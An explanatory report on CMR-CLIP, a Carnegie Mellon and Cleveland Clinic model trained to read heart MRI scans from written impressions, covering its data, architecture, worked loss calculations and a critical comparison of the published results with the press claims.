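# CMR-CLIP: the Carnegie Mellon and Cleveland Clinic AI that learned to read heart MRI scans from written reports

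## What was announced, and why are heart MRI scans hard to read?

CMR-CLIP is an artificial intelligence system for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the heart. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Cleveland Clinic, a nonprofit hospital group, built it from heart scans and the summaries doctors had already written about them. CMR stands for cardiovascular magnetic resonance, specialists' term for the exam, and CLIP stands for contrastive language-image pretraining, a way of training a model to match pictures with text.

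Carnegie Mellon and Cleveland Clinic announced CMR-CLIP on 21 May 2026. Cleveland Clinic (2026) claimed in its news release that the team trained the system on more than 13,000 patient studies (a study is one patient's complete exam), that it beat general-purpose AI models by up to 35%, and that its accuracy reached 99% for certain heart conditions. However, the release has "up to 35%" under its headline and "more than 35%" in its text, and Narang (2026), in *AI Model Improves Interpretation of Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging Scans*, put the number of training studies at 11,028. All three claims are examined in later sections.

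Nakashima, Qiu and colleagues published the research behind the announcement in Nature Communications as *Contrastive Language Image Pretraining for a Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Image Embedding*. Seven of the eleven authors list Cleveland Clinic as their employer, three list Carnegie Mellon, and one lists Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company. Three people speak publicly for the project. Ding Zhao, a mechanical engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, led the research with David Chen of Cleveland Clinic. Deborah Kwon, a cardiologist who directs cardiac MRI at Cleveland Clinic, was the study's clinical lead. Chen has since said the technology is still in the research phase.

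### What a cardiac MRI study contains

The heart is three-dimensional and always moving, and an MRI scanner records it as flat slices. Chen said in Cleveland Clinic's *How AI Could Help Doctors Read Heart MRIs Faster* (2026) that each scan has more than a thousand images. CMR-CLIP uses two kinds of these images.

Cine images are short films that each follow one slice of the heart as it beats, so a doctor can see how large the chambers are, how thick the walls are and whether every part of the wall squeezes as it should. Late gadolinium enhancement, or LGE, produces still images of the heart muscle. Staff inject a contrast agent that contains the metal gadolinium and, according to Radiology Today, wait 10 to 15 minutes, after which scarred muscle shows up bright white. If a film shows that part of a wall barely moves, the LGE images can help explain why. A large, sharply defined scar suggests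 a past blockage of blood flow, while diffuse brightness suggests some other disease.

The scanner takes both kinds of image from several angles. Short-axis slices cut across the heart and show the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, as a ring. The reader can calculate the chamber's volume from a stack of these slices. Long-axis slices run from the base of the heart to its tip. The four-chamber view shows all the chambers, the two-chamber view shows the left atrium and left ventricle, and the three-chamber view shows those two plus the outlet to the aorta, the body's main artery.

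About 95% of the studies the team used contained between 400 and 500 cine and LGE images, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*, which holds the referees' comments and the team's replies. Chen's figure of a thousand is much higher because a full exam includes other material that CMR-CLIP does not use, such as perfusion images, which track blood flowing into the heart muscle.

A hypothetical patient shows how a scan becomes a written report. A 68-year-old man gets short of breath on the stairs. An ultrasound shows that the wall of his left ventricle is thick, and his cardiologist orders a heart MRI to find out why. The scan typically takes 45 to 60 minutes, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Cardiac MRI 7 New and Emerging Developments to Be Aware Of*, but about 30 minutes at Cleveland Clinic, which performs more than 4,000 a year.

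The person reading the scan then traces the inside of the left ventricle at its fullest and at its emptiest. If it holds 120 milliliters at its fullest and 54 at its emptiest, each beat pumps out 66 milliliters, or 55% of the blood. This percentage is the ejection fraction, the standard measure of how well a heart pumps. The reader also judges how each of 17 segments of the wall moves, and notes where the LGE images are bright and how far the brightness extends. Hundley, Bluemke and colleagues (2022), in *Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance (SCMR) guidelines for reporting cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, recommend reporting all of these, along with closing statements that combine the results into a diagnosis. For a routine scan, they recommend completing the final report within two business days where possible.

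At Cleveland Clinic, those closing statements go in a section called "impression", which sums up the main findings, names the likely diagnoses and recommends next steps, usually in 30 to 150 words. For the man on the stairs, it might state that the left ventricle is thick but pumps normally, that diffuse bright areas raise suspicion of amyloidosis, and that a nuclear scan should follow. Hardly any of this comes from a single image. The suspicion of amyloidosis, for example, is based on both the thick wall in the films and the bright muscle in the LGE images. This makes it hard to pair a report's sentences with individual images when training an AI model.

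### Why readings take long and readers are few

Cleveland Clinic says even a trained specialist needs 40 minutes or more to read one exam. For comparison, Kwee, Amasha and Kwee (2024), in *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, asked 144 radiologists how long they needed to read MRI scans of joints, and the median answers ranged from 8 minutes for a knee to 11 for a wrist. Heart scans take longer partly because the specialist has to search for disease. Chen said a small area of disease may appear in only two or three of the thousand images.

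Independent figures for heart scans cover either less or more work than one ordinary adult reading. HealthExec reported that a trained physician typically needs about 13 minutes to analyze heart function, which is one step of the reading. The *Survey of centers performing cardiovascular magnetic resonance* covered clinics for children and for people born with heart defects, where a senior physician spent 126 to 130 minutes on average performing and reporting an exam. These patients have complicated hearts, and the figure includes time at the scanner. Given these numbers, 40 minutes for a full adult reading is plausible, though that estimate comes from a hospital that helped build the product.

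Reading these scans requires a radiologist or cardiologist with up to two years of advanced training, according to Cleveland Clinic's *AI System Combines Images With Written Impressions to Accurately Read Cardiac MRI*. Few doctors do this work. *The Merits, Limitations, and Future Directions of Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in Cardiac MRI* cites payment data from Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, showing that 582 physicians across 45 states provided cardiac MRI services in 2017. That was 85% more than in 2012, but demand is growing too. The Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance, the field's professional body, argued in its white paper *Challenges and opportunities for early career medical professionals in cardiovascular magnetic resonance* that the number of trainees in North America has not kept pace with the need for readers.

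In *Regional variability of cardiovascular magnetic resonance access and utilization*, Li, Ho and colleagues (2024) counted 591 US centers that billed Medicare for at least one cardiac MRI in 2018. The national rate was about 16 centers per million people in traditional Medicare, compared with 4.4 in Maine. These figures overstate availability, since nearly half of the centers that billed for the most common type of exam did so fewer than ten times in a year. Cardiac MRI made up less than 1% of noninvasive heart imaging in the US between 2011 and 2015, which helps explain why AI developers have had so little data to work with.

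The shortage means patients have to wait for scans. Li and colleagues found that 45% of the 112 centers that answered a survey had waits of two weeks to a month, and another 33% had waits of one to three months. Waits appear to be longer in Italy, where 42% of respondents in *Current trends and challenges in the clinical use of cardiovascular magnetic resonance* reported typical outpatient waits of more than three months.

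Reading time is only part of what holds cardiac MRI back. *Barriers to cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging scan performance and reporting by cardiologists* (Betemariam, Aleka and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 studies and found that the barriers include too few scanners, high costs and too little training. Software that reads scans faster could ease the shortage of readers, but it would not help a patient whose nearest suitable scanner is three hours away.

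Doctors who read these scans also disagree. Kwon told Narang that reports vary from doctor to doctor and can leave the physician who ordered the scan unsure what to do next. LGE is especially hard to read consistently. In their replies to the referees, the developers cited research in which expert cardiologists disagreed about how much enhancement a scan showed, and sometimes about whether it showed any. CMR-CLIP learned from reports by doctors who face the same difficulty.

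### The four diseases in the tests

The accuracy figures in the announcement are for four cardiomyopathies, or diseases of the heart muscle. How much each result means depends partly on the team's working definitions of these diseases, which appear in the *Peer Review File*.

*Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* is an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, often inherited. The team required a left ventricular wall thicker than 15 millimeters, with no extra load on the heart (such as from long-standing high blood pressure) and no foreign material in the muscle that could explain the thickness.

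*Cardiac amyloidosis* can look similar on a scan, but the heart wall is thick because misfolded proteins have built up in it and made it stiff. The team accepted a case only after a biopsy or a positive pyrophosphate scan, a nuclear imaging test for the disease.

*Ischemic cardiomyopathy* is heart damage from poor blood supply, usually after a heart attack or years of narrowed coronary arteries. To meet the criteria, a patient needed an ejection fraction below 40% plus either enhancement on the LGE images or a confirmed coronary artery blockage.

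*Non-ischemic cardiomyopathy* is heart muscle disease that isn't caused by poor blood supply. In these tests, the group consists of patients with heart failure, no sign of poor blood supply and no other specific explanation. The printed definition also requires a "preserved" ejection fraction, which may be a mistake for "reduced", because doctors mostly use "non-ischemic cardiomyopathy" for hearts that pump weakly.

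Amyloidosis was confirmed using evidence from outside the MRI scan. The definition of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, however, included a measurement from the scan itself, so a model that captures wall thickness well has an advantage in identifying that disease.

### How to read the scores

To test a model, researchers need scans with known answers, called labels, such as "enlarged left ventricle: yes". CMR-CLIP trained without hand-made labels but still needed labels for testing. For findings such as an enlarged ventricle, the team used a language model to extract the labels from the written impressions in the reports. For the four diseases, people reviewed patients' medical records to establish the final diagnosis. A good score on the findings means that the model agrees with the report, including any mistakes in it.

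Accuracy, the share of scans that a model sorts correctly, can be nearly worthless as a measure for a rare disease. Suppose 5 of 100 patients have amyloidosis. A model that labels every patient negative is 95% accurate, although it misses all 5. A model that detects 4 of the 5 but also raises 6 false alarms is 93% accurate.

| Model | Patients found (of 5) | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
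| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Looks for the disease | 4 | 6 | 93% | 0.53 |

The useless model has the higher accuracy because 95 of the 100 patients are healthy and it labels all of them correctly. But its F1 score is zero because it finds none of the true cases. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. For the other model, these shares are 4 of 5 (0.8) and 4 of 10 (0.4). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.64 / 1.2, or about 0.53.

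This happens with real models too. Nakashima and colleagues tested BiomedCLIP, a model trained on images and captions from medical papers, on ACDC, a public set of heart scans from the University Hospital of Dijon in France. In picking out patients who had had a heart attack, BiomedCLIP had an accuracy of 82.5% but an F1 score of 0.000, because it did not correctly identify any of them.

The third measure, AUC (short for "area under the curve"), is calculated from the scores behind the yes-or-no answers. Most models give each scan a score, and someone then decides how high it must be to count as a "yes". AUC is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. In the example above, 5 sick and 95 healthy patients make 475 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. If the sick patient has the higher score in 450 of them, the AUC is 450 /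 475, or about 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5, and BiomedCLIP's AUC on the heart attack task was 0.490.

But a high AUC does not guarantee usable alarms. The model with 4 correct alarms and 6 false ones could have that same AUC of 0.95, and a doctor who acted on its alarms would be wrong more often than right.

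## How does the system learn from written reports instead of labels?

CMR-CLIP's training method began with X-rays. Hospitals hold vast archives of images that doctors have described in writing, but most AI training needs labels instead of written descriptions. Developers usually either paid experts to label images by hand, which produced good but small datasets, or wrote rules that searched the reports for certain words and turned each match into a label. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, objected that such rules are often inaccurate, cover only a few categories and work poorly at hospitals where doctors write in a different style.

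Their own method, ConVIRT, doesn't need labels. A neural network called the image encoder turns an X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Another network, the text encoder, does the same for a sentence drawn at random from the report. Training adjusts both encoders so that the embedding of an X-ray is close to that of its own report and far from those of other patients' reports. The image encoder therefore has to learn to detect the features that distinguish one report from another, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, without anyone listing these findings beforehand.

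Zhang and colleagues trained one image encoder on about 217,000 pairs of chest X-rays and text, and another on 48,000 pairs for bones. They compared these with an encoder first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled everyday photographs. On all four classification tasks, the ConVIRT encoders did as well or better with a tenth of the labeled examples. Contrastive training on images alone helped much less. The researchers attributed this to how similar medical images look. A healthy chest and a sick one differ in small details, and the text describes the ones that matter.

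OpenAI researchers then applied a simplified version of ConVIRT to 400 million images and captions from the internet to create CLIP, from which CMR-CLIP takes its name. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first trained a model to predict each caption word by word, but it learned slowly because people can describe the same photo in many ways. Matching whole captions to images was far more efficient. CLIP could also sort photos into categories without labeled examples by comparing each photo with a written description of each category. CMR-CLIP's zero-shot tests work the same way.

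### Why a heart scan needs more than a caption

ConVIRT and CLIP each match one picture with one short text. That suits a chest X-ray exam, which usually has one or two views, but a heart MRI has hundreds of images and a single report about all of them. *Multimodal Representation Learning of Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ventricular septal defect, a hole in the wall between the heart's two lower chambers. The hole often requires surgery, yet it may be visible in only one or two slices out of dozens. If training paired the sentence about the hole with random images from the exam, most of those images would not show it.

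A single sentence, like the one about suspected amyloidosis, may also depend on many images. Experts could mark the relevant images for every sentence, but the method is supposed to avoid that kind of hand-labeling.

The team's 2023 solution, a model called CMRformer, matches the whole exam with the whole closing summary. It joins the images into a sequence, like a video, and the network learns which frames matter. Researchers who match videos with captions had faced a similar problem, because a clip captioned as a basketball player's winning shot may also contain several seconds of ordinary play and celebration.

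Results from CMRformer, the direct predecessor of CMR-CLIP, give an early indication of how much training on heart scans and reports helps. Qiu and colleagues began with a video encoder already trained on 2.5 million captioned general videos. They froze it and trained simple classifiers on its embeddings, which gave an AUC of 0.69 for non-ischemic cardiomyopathy and 0.62 for ischemic cardiomyopathy. Training on heart scans and reports raised these figures to 0.84 and 0.79. Some of that gain may have come from training on heart scans regardless of the text paired with them, and this comparison can't separate the effect of the scans from that of the reports.

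### Turning an exam into 64 frames

The dataset began as 41,936 heart MRI studies from Cleveland Clinic. Software used the scanner's own description of each image series to work out its type and view, and the team then removed every study that met any of these conditions, according to the *Peer Review File*:

- It lacked a required series. These were cine films in the four-chamber and short-axis views, plus LGE images in the four-chamber, short-axis, two-chamber and three-chamber views.
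- Its middle-slice cine films had fewer than 30 frames.
- Its short-axis LGE stack had fewer than 10 slices or more than 15.
- The team could not retrieve its report.

This left 13,786 studies, about a third of the original number. The studies without the required scans were typically shortened exams for diseases of the aorta or the heart valves. CMR-CLIP therefore learned mainly from full exams of the ventricles. Its need for so many scan types also makes it harder to use elsewhere.

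A rule-based program then found the section headings in each report and extracted the impression. It also removed bullet points, numbering and stock phrases about communication with other staff. The team kept synonyms and abbreviations so that the model would train on different wordings of the same finding. Patients' names and exam dates mostly appear in other sections of the report, so extracting only the impression also removed most identifying details. Another program searched the impressions for any that remained, and people checked what it flagged.

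The images took more arranging because they don't all vary in the same way. The team ordered the cine frames by time and the images in the short-axis LGE stack by depth, from one end of the ventricle to the other. Each of the other three LGE views is a single still image, which the team repeated until it took up as many frames as the stack. The team then joined everything into one sequence and took 64 evenly spaced frames.

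Suppose the man who gets short of breath on the stairs has two cine films of 30 frames each, an LGE stack of 12 slices, and three LGE stills. Each still is copied 12 times, so there are 60 cine frames and 48 LGE frames, or 108 in all. Taking 64 evenly spaced frames from these gives about 36 cine frames and 28 LGE frames. Nakashima and colleagues also used 36 frames when they ran the model on cine images alone, and 28 when they ran it on LGE images alone.

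In this example, the 28 LGE frames contain only about ten different images: seven of the 12 slices in the stack, plus the three stills. A small scar that appears only in the other five slices would be missing from that sample. CMRformer partly addressed this during testing by taking several samples from slightly different starting points and averaging their embeddings, so a frame missing from one sample could appear in another. The developers chose 64 frames because retrieval of matching reports improved as they added more frames.

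The cine films leave out more, because CMR-CLIP gets only the middle slice of the short-axis stack that a doctor would use, along with the four-chamber view. These films show how the left ventricle squeezes at that level and how the four chambers move in one long-axis plane. A weak patch of wall near the tip of the heart could be missing from the short-axis film and show up only if the four-chamber view crosses it.

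The team's description of the preprocessing implies that the model uses two films from each study, or about 27,600 across all 13,786 studies. Cleveland Clinic's announcement said the system learned from "hundreds of thousands of motion sequences", but that figure better describes the whole dataset, which includes more than 260,000 cine films.

### From pixels and words to 512 numbers

The video encoder is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Transformers process sequences of small pieces, so the encoder first divides each frame of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 196 patches per frame and 12,544 for the full sequence. The encoder then turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers and adds information about where in the frame the patch lies and which frame it comes from.

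The patches then exchange information through a process called attention. For each patch, the network calculates how relevant certain other patches are and mixes in information from them accordingly. Comparing every patch with every other would take about 157 million comparisons each time. CMR-CLIP's encoder, like CMRformer's, splits the work into two steps:

1. **Across time.** Each patch looks at the patches in the same position in all 64 frames. For a patch on the wall of the ventricle, this can reveal how the wall moves during a heartbeat.
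2. **Across space.** Each patch looks at the 196 patches in its own frame. This can reveal, for example, how thick the wall is compared with the chamber.

Each patch now needs about 260 comparisons (64 plus 196), or roughly 3.3 million for the whole sequence, about a 48th of the full number. These figures are calculated from the published dimensions. The encoder repeats the two steps in 12 blocks, and a summary token (an extra item that stands for no particular patch) gathers the result.

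The word "time" applies only loosely to that first step, because just the 36 cine frames at the start of the sequence show motion. The rest are still images. The sequence also changes view several times, so a position that contains the wall of the left ventricle in a short-axis frame may contain an atrium, or lung, in a four-chamber frame. The encoder has to learn from the frame numbers which comparisons make sense. Treating the exam as a video let the team use an existing type of network.

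CMR-CLIP processes the text with Bio_ClinicalBERT, a language model already trained on hospital notes. CMRformer had used DistilBERT, a smaller model for general English. Bio_ClinicalBERT splits the impression into words and word fragments, uses attention to relate each piece to the others, and produces a summary of the whole passage.

A final layer on each side then converts the scan or text summary into 512 numbers in a shared space, where the computer can compare the two directly. Because the two encoders run separately, a hospital would need to process each scan and each report only once. Comparing all 2,758 scans in the main test set with all 2,758 reports takes 5,516 encoder runs, followed by quick arithmetic. A network that had to process each possible scan-report pair together would need about 7.6 million runs.

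Nakashima and colleagues list these training settings:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 16 | How many scan and report pairs the model compares at a time |
| Epochs | 100 | How many times it goes through the training data |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | How large each adjustment is |
| Optimizer | AdamW | The rule that turns errors into adjustments |
| Hardware | 4 GPUs | The processors that do the calculations |
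| Embedding size | 512 | How many numbers represent a scan or a report |

Apart from the text encoder and a slightly different optimizer, the listed settings closely match those of CMRformer. Four processors is modest hardware by current AI standards, but the team declined a referee's request to repeat the training with different random starting points because it would cost too much. The published results therefore come from one training run, and nobody knows how much the results of another run would differ.

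### The matching exercise, worked by hand

During training, the model gets a batch of scans and their reports and has to work out which belong together. A formula called the loss measures how badly it does, and training adjusts the encoders to bring the loss down. For one scan, the formula is:

loss = −ln ( e^(s_own / σ) ÷ sum of e^(s / σ) over all reports in the batch )

Here *s* is the similarity between the scan's embedding and a report's embedding. It is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The term s_own is the similarity with the scan's own report. The number σ is called the temperature; the lower it is, the more the formula exaggerates small differences in similarity.

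Take a batch of three patients. Patient 1 is the man with the thick heart wall and diffuse bright areas. Patient 2 has a scar from an old heart attack and a weak heart, and patient 3 is healthy. Halfway through training, the similarities might look like this:

| | Report 1 (thick wall) | Report 2 (scar) | Report 3 (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan 1 | **0.6** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Scan 2 | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.2 |
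| Scan 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | **0.5** |

The correct pairs, in bold, already have the highest similarity in each row, but scan 1 is almost as close to the wrong report 2. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 turns the similarities for scan 1 into 6, 5 and 2. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to those powers gives 403.4, 148.4 and 7.4, which add up to 559.2. The correct report gets 403.4 of that total, or 72%, which can be read as the probability the model assigns to it. The loss for scan 1 is −ln 0.72, or about 0.327. If that probability had been 100%, the loss would have been zero.

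The same calculation then runs in the other direction. Report 1 has similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 with the three scans, and its own scan gets 84%. The full results are:

| Patient | Scan finds its report | Loss | Report finds its scan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.327 | 84% | 0.170 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.025 | 87% | 0.143 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.408 | 91% | 0.095 |
| Average | | 0.253 | | 0.136 |

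CMRformer's loss is the sum of the two averages, here 0.389, and CMR-CLIP's settings list the same loss function. A model that was only guessing would give each option a probability of one third, for a total loss of about 2.197. Both directions matter because it can be easy to match a scan to its report but hard to match that report to its scan. For example, a vague report might fit every scan in the batch equally well.

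The percentages also determine how training changes the embeddings. For scan 1, the model assigned 28% to the wrong reports, nearly all of it to report 2. The next adjustment pulls scan 1 toward its own report and pushes it away from report 2, while report 3 has little effect because its percentage was so small. Over many batches, the encoders have to learn to distinguish a thick wall with diffuse brightness from a wall with a scar, without labels for either category.

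### When two patients have the same report

The loss treats every report except a scan's own as wrong. Suppose patient 2 also has a thick wall and diffuse bright areas, and doctors described both patients in nearly the same words. A model that interpreted both exams perfectly would put scan 1 equally close to both reports. With similarities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the correct report gets a probability of just under 50%, and the loss for scan 1 more than doubles, from 0.327 to about 0.702. Training then pushes scan 1 away from patient 2's report, even though that report describes it accurately.

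Researchers call such pairs false negatives. *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI* (Obaido, Mienye and colleagues, 2026) warns that they arise when patients with the same diagnosis are in the same batch, and that they can make a model less accurate and its probabilities less trustworthy. Heart scans seem especially prone to this problem because many patients share a few common diagnoses and many others have unremarkable hearts.

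How often this happens depends on how repetitive the reports are. If one report in ten were a standard statement that the heart looks normal, about 49% of random batches of 16 would contain at least two of them. In every pass through the data, training would pull a scan with that report toward its own report once, but would also wrongly push it away from an average of 1.5 near-copies.

The developers have some evidence of how repetitive the reports are, from a check they ran after a referee asked whether the model might reproduce patients' reports word for word. For each test impression, they found the most similar one in the training set and measured the overlap. The average was 0.463 on ROUGE-L, a score that compares the order of words and reaches 1 for identical texts, so most impressions were not word-for-word copies. But two doctors can describe the same findings in different words,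 and the loss would push those patients apart as well.

A small batch reduces the number of these collisions, but it also makes the matching task easier. CMR-CLIP compares each scan with 15 wrong reports at a time, or at most 1,500 over 100 passes. CLIP used batches of 32,768, so it compared each image with 32,767 wrong captions. With only 15 wrong reports to rule out, a model can often find the right one from something obvious, such as whether the heart is enlarged, so training does less to teach it subtle signs of disease. The published tests don't vary the batch size, so it's unclear which effect matters more.

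### What "without labels" means

Cleveland Clinic described the system as working "without the need for manually labeled training data". This is true in the narrow sense that nobody tagged the training scans for CMR-CLIP. Using the reports also saved work, because they already existed.

The system still depends on human expertise, because a specialist read every scan in the training set and wrote down what it showed. Cleveland Clinic quotes 40 minutes per exam, so the 11,028 exams represent about 7,350 hours of expert reading. Hospitals had already paid for that work as part of patient care, and CMR-CLIP reused it. The developers most want to help hospitals that have scanners but few trained readers, but those hospitals could not build such a system from their own archives.

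Researchers have not agreed on a name for this kind of learning. Radford and colleagues noted that four earlier papers had described similar methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. The CMR-CLIP team uses "self-supervised". Radford's group preferred the term natural language supervision, which seems more accurate here because doctors supply the answers, in sentences instead of categories.

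Both encoders were already pretrained, according to *CMRCLIP*, makiyeah's model card for the released weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts). Bio_ClinicalBERT had learned medical language from hospital notes, and CMRformer's video encoder had learned from captioned web videos. This pretraining probably matters a great deal with so little data. CLIP started from scratch, but it had 400 million pairs, about 36,000 times as many as CMR-CLIP.

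Testing the system still used labels. A fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA language model extracted them from the reports' impressions, a modern form of the label extraction that Zhang and colleagues had criticized.

Clinical fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, reviewed 1,939 cases to assign disease labels, and a senior cardiologist checked the results. The team used 1,357 of these cases to train disease classifiers on top of CMR-CLIP's embeddings and kept 582 for testing. CMR-CLIP learned to represent heart scans without hand-made labels, but the classifiers behind its best-known accuracy figures needed them for training.

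### How many studies trained the model

The announcement's figure of "more than 13,000" includes studies that the model never trained on. The dataset has 13,786 studies from 12,500 patients. Women account for 6,133 of the studies and men for 7,653, and the average age is 54. The team set aside 2,758 studies for testing, which left 11,028. Narang reported that number, and Radiology Business' *AI system accurately interprets cardiac MRI scans* rounded it to "over 11,000".

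| | Studies |
|---|---|
| Original archive | 41,936 |
| Left after exclusions | 13,786 |
| Held out for testing | 2,758 |
| Left for developing the model | 11,028 |

The developers used the inflated number before the press office did. In text they quoted to the referees, they wrote that CMR-CLIP trained on 13,786 studies.

Even 11,028 training studies may be somewhat high. That figure comes from the 2023 paper, in which the team used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The developers told the referees that they had split the data 70/10/20 for CMR-CLIP. The middle 10% would normally be a validation set, used to monitor training and choose settings. If that split covered all 13,786 studies, the model was trained on about 9,650.

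They also said they had split the data by patient, so that nobody's scans ended up in both training and testing. Otherwise, a model could do well on a returning patient simply by recognizing a familiar heart. The size of the test set casts slight doubt on whether the split was by patient. It has 2,758 studies, the same number as in 2023, which is one fifth of 13,786, rounded up. A random split by study would give that number automatically, but a random split by patient would give it only by chance. The team may have chosen patients until it reached the target. Any effect would be limited, since only about 1,300 studies in the dataset are repeat exams.

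With this method, a few thousand studies could make a noticeable difference. *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography* (Hamamci, Er and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model, CT-CLIP, trained on chest CT scans (detailed X-ray images taken in slices) and their reports. The researchers repeated the training with different amounts of their data, from about 10% to 100%, and the model's scores kept rising as the data grew. Their full dataset has 25,692 scans, nearly twice as many as the heart dataset.

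### What the impression leaves out

Hamamci and colleagues also tested which part of a report is most useful for training. Radiologists usually describe what they see in the "findings" section, then summarize it in the "impression" section. CT-CLIP detected abnormalities best when trained on both sections, less well when trained on findings alone, and worst when trained on impressions alone, as CMR-CLIP was.

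Qiu and colleagues used shorter texts because the findings section of a heart report contains tables of measurements that a text encoder can't easily learn from, and because much of the rest of the report has little to do with the images. Chest CT findings may be easier for a language model to learn from. So the CT result doesn't prove that CMR-CLIP would improve with longer texts, and Qiu's team has not published its own comparison.

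Still, without the findings, CMR-CLIP learns much less about the minor abnormalities doctors noticed than about what they considered most important. If the man on the stairs also has a slightly enlarged right ventricle, his doctor may record it in the findings but omit it from an impression that is mostly about amyloidosis. The images would then show the enlargement, but CMR-CLIP would have no text to connect it with.

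## How much better is it than general-purpose models?

Cleveland Clinic's claim that CMR-CLIP beats general-purpose AI by up to 35% appears to come from zero-shot tests, in which a model sorts scans by comparing them with a written description. To look for enlarged left ventricles, for example, Nakashima and colleagues compared each scan with the sentences "Left ventricle is dilated" and "Left ventricle is enlarged in size". The text encoder turns these sentences into embeddings, as it does with reports, and the scan's score is how similar its own embedding is to theirs.

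In its release, Cleveland Clinic explained "zero-shot" as meaning that the model "had never been directly trained on those specific labels". That is correct, but the model had trained on thousands of impressions from the same hospital, many of which must have mentioned enlarged ventricles. Chen went further on the hospital's site for doctors, saying that the model could recognize conditions beyond those it had trained on. The main zero-shot test can't show that, because its seven findings are routine entries in heart MRI reports.

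The test covered the 2,758 held-out studies from Cleveland Clinic. These are the AUCs that Nakashima and colleagues published, with averages calculated from them:

| Finding | CMR-CLIP | VideoMAE-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle pumps weakly | 0.794 | **0.863** | 0.564 | 0.569 |
| Right ventricle pumps weakly | 0.734 | **0.749** | 0.550 | 0.539 |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 0.806 | **0.825** | 0.576 | 0.553 |
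| Enlarged right ventricle | **0.775** | 0.753 | 0.565 | 0.488 |
| Thickened left ventricle (hypertrophy) | 0.849 | **0.928** | 0.433 | 0.475 |
| Enhancement on LGE images | **0.680** | 0.651 | 0.501 | 0.498 |
| Widened aorta | **0.709** | 0.608 | 0.487 | 0.447 |
| Average (calculated) | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.525 | 0.510 |

CMR-CLIP did best on hypertrophy. Given one patient with hypertrophy and one without, it scored the patient with hypertrophy higher about 85% of the time (an AUC of about 0.85). It did worst on enhancement, at 68%. For an enlarged right ventricle, a rarer finding, its AUC was 0.775, its accuracy was 69.9% and its F1 score was 0.251. These last two figures imply that it correctly identified about 139 patients with an enlarged right ventricle and made about 830 errors, counting both false alarms and missed cases.

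### Where the 35% comes from

Reports of CMR-CLIP's lead vary. The release gives it as both "up to 35%" and "more than 35%". Cleveland Clinic's site for doctors put it at "32% or more" over two other CLIP systems, with myocardial fibrosis (scarring) and left ventricular hypertrophy as examples. A referee of the first draft by Nakashima and colleagues wrote that CMR-CLIP beat the models it was compared with by 35–42% in zero-shot tests.

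None of these sources includes the calculation, and the percentages can mean different things. A model with an AUC of 0.70 is 20 percentage points ahead of a model with 0.50, but its score is also 40% higher. The published results give these leads for the two findings that Cleveland Clinic named (all calculated, with enhancement standing in for scarring):

| CMR-CLIP's lead | Hypertrophy, over OpenAI CLIP | Hypertrophy, over BiomedCLIP | Enhancement, over OpenAI CLIP | Enhancement, over BiomedCLIP |
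|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, in points | 42 | 37 | 18 | 18 |
| AUC, relative | 96% | 79% | 36% | 37% |
| F1 score, in points | 35 | 30 | 12 | 14 |

"Up to 35%" would fit the F1 scores, where the largest gap for any of the seven findings is 35 points, for hypertrophy. "More than 35%" would fit the AUC gaps for hypertrophy or the top of the referee's range, although the referee had an earlier version of the results. Only the relative gains in AUC reach 32% for both scarring and hypertrophy, but they go as high as 96%, so they can't explain "up to 35%". The number may also come from another of the team's tests. The published documents don't show which calculation Cleveland Clinic used, or whether it used the same one each time.

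CMR-CLIP is far ahead on hypertrophy by any of these measures, with an AUC of 0.849. But OpenAI CLIP's 0.433 and BiomedCLIP's 0.475 are both worse than random guessing, which would score 0.5. CMR-CLIP is about 0.35 above that level.

### The two general-purpose models

OpenAI CLIP dates from 2021 and BiomedCLIP from 2023. Both learned from single captioned pictures, and neither was trained to read an entire heart MRI exam. Their highest AUC on any of the seven findings was 0.576.

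Beating these models shows that a model needs training on heart scans to read heart scans, which few people would have doubted. Most readers of a 2026 news release would probably take "general-purpose AI" to mean ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The team's published comparisons include none of these, so they are little evidence of how CMR-CLIP compares with those systems.

Cleveland Clinic also claimed that CMR-CLIP did about as well with one labeled example as the other programs did with 32. The claim is based on few-shot tests and is true on average. CMR-CLIP's average AUC across the seven findings was 0.654 with one example, compared with 0.610 for OpenAI CLIP and 0.631 for BiomedCLIP with 32 examples, though BiomedCLIP was ahead on three of the findings.

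However, CMR-CLIP did worse with one labeled scan than with none. Its zero-shot average, using only a written description, was 0.764. It averaged 0.748 with four labeled scans and 0.792 with eight, so a hospital would need to label somewhere between four and eight scans to improve on the written description. These averages, too, are calculated from the published results.

### A rival with the same training data

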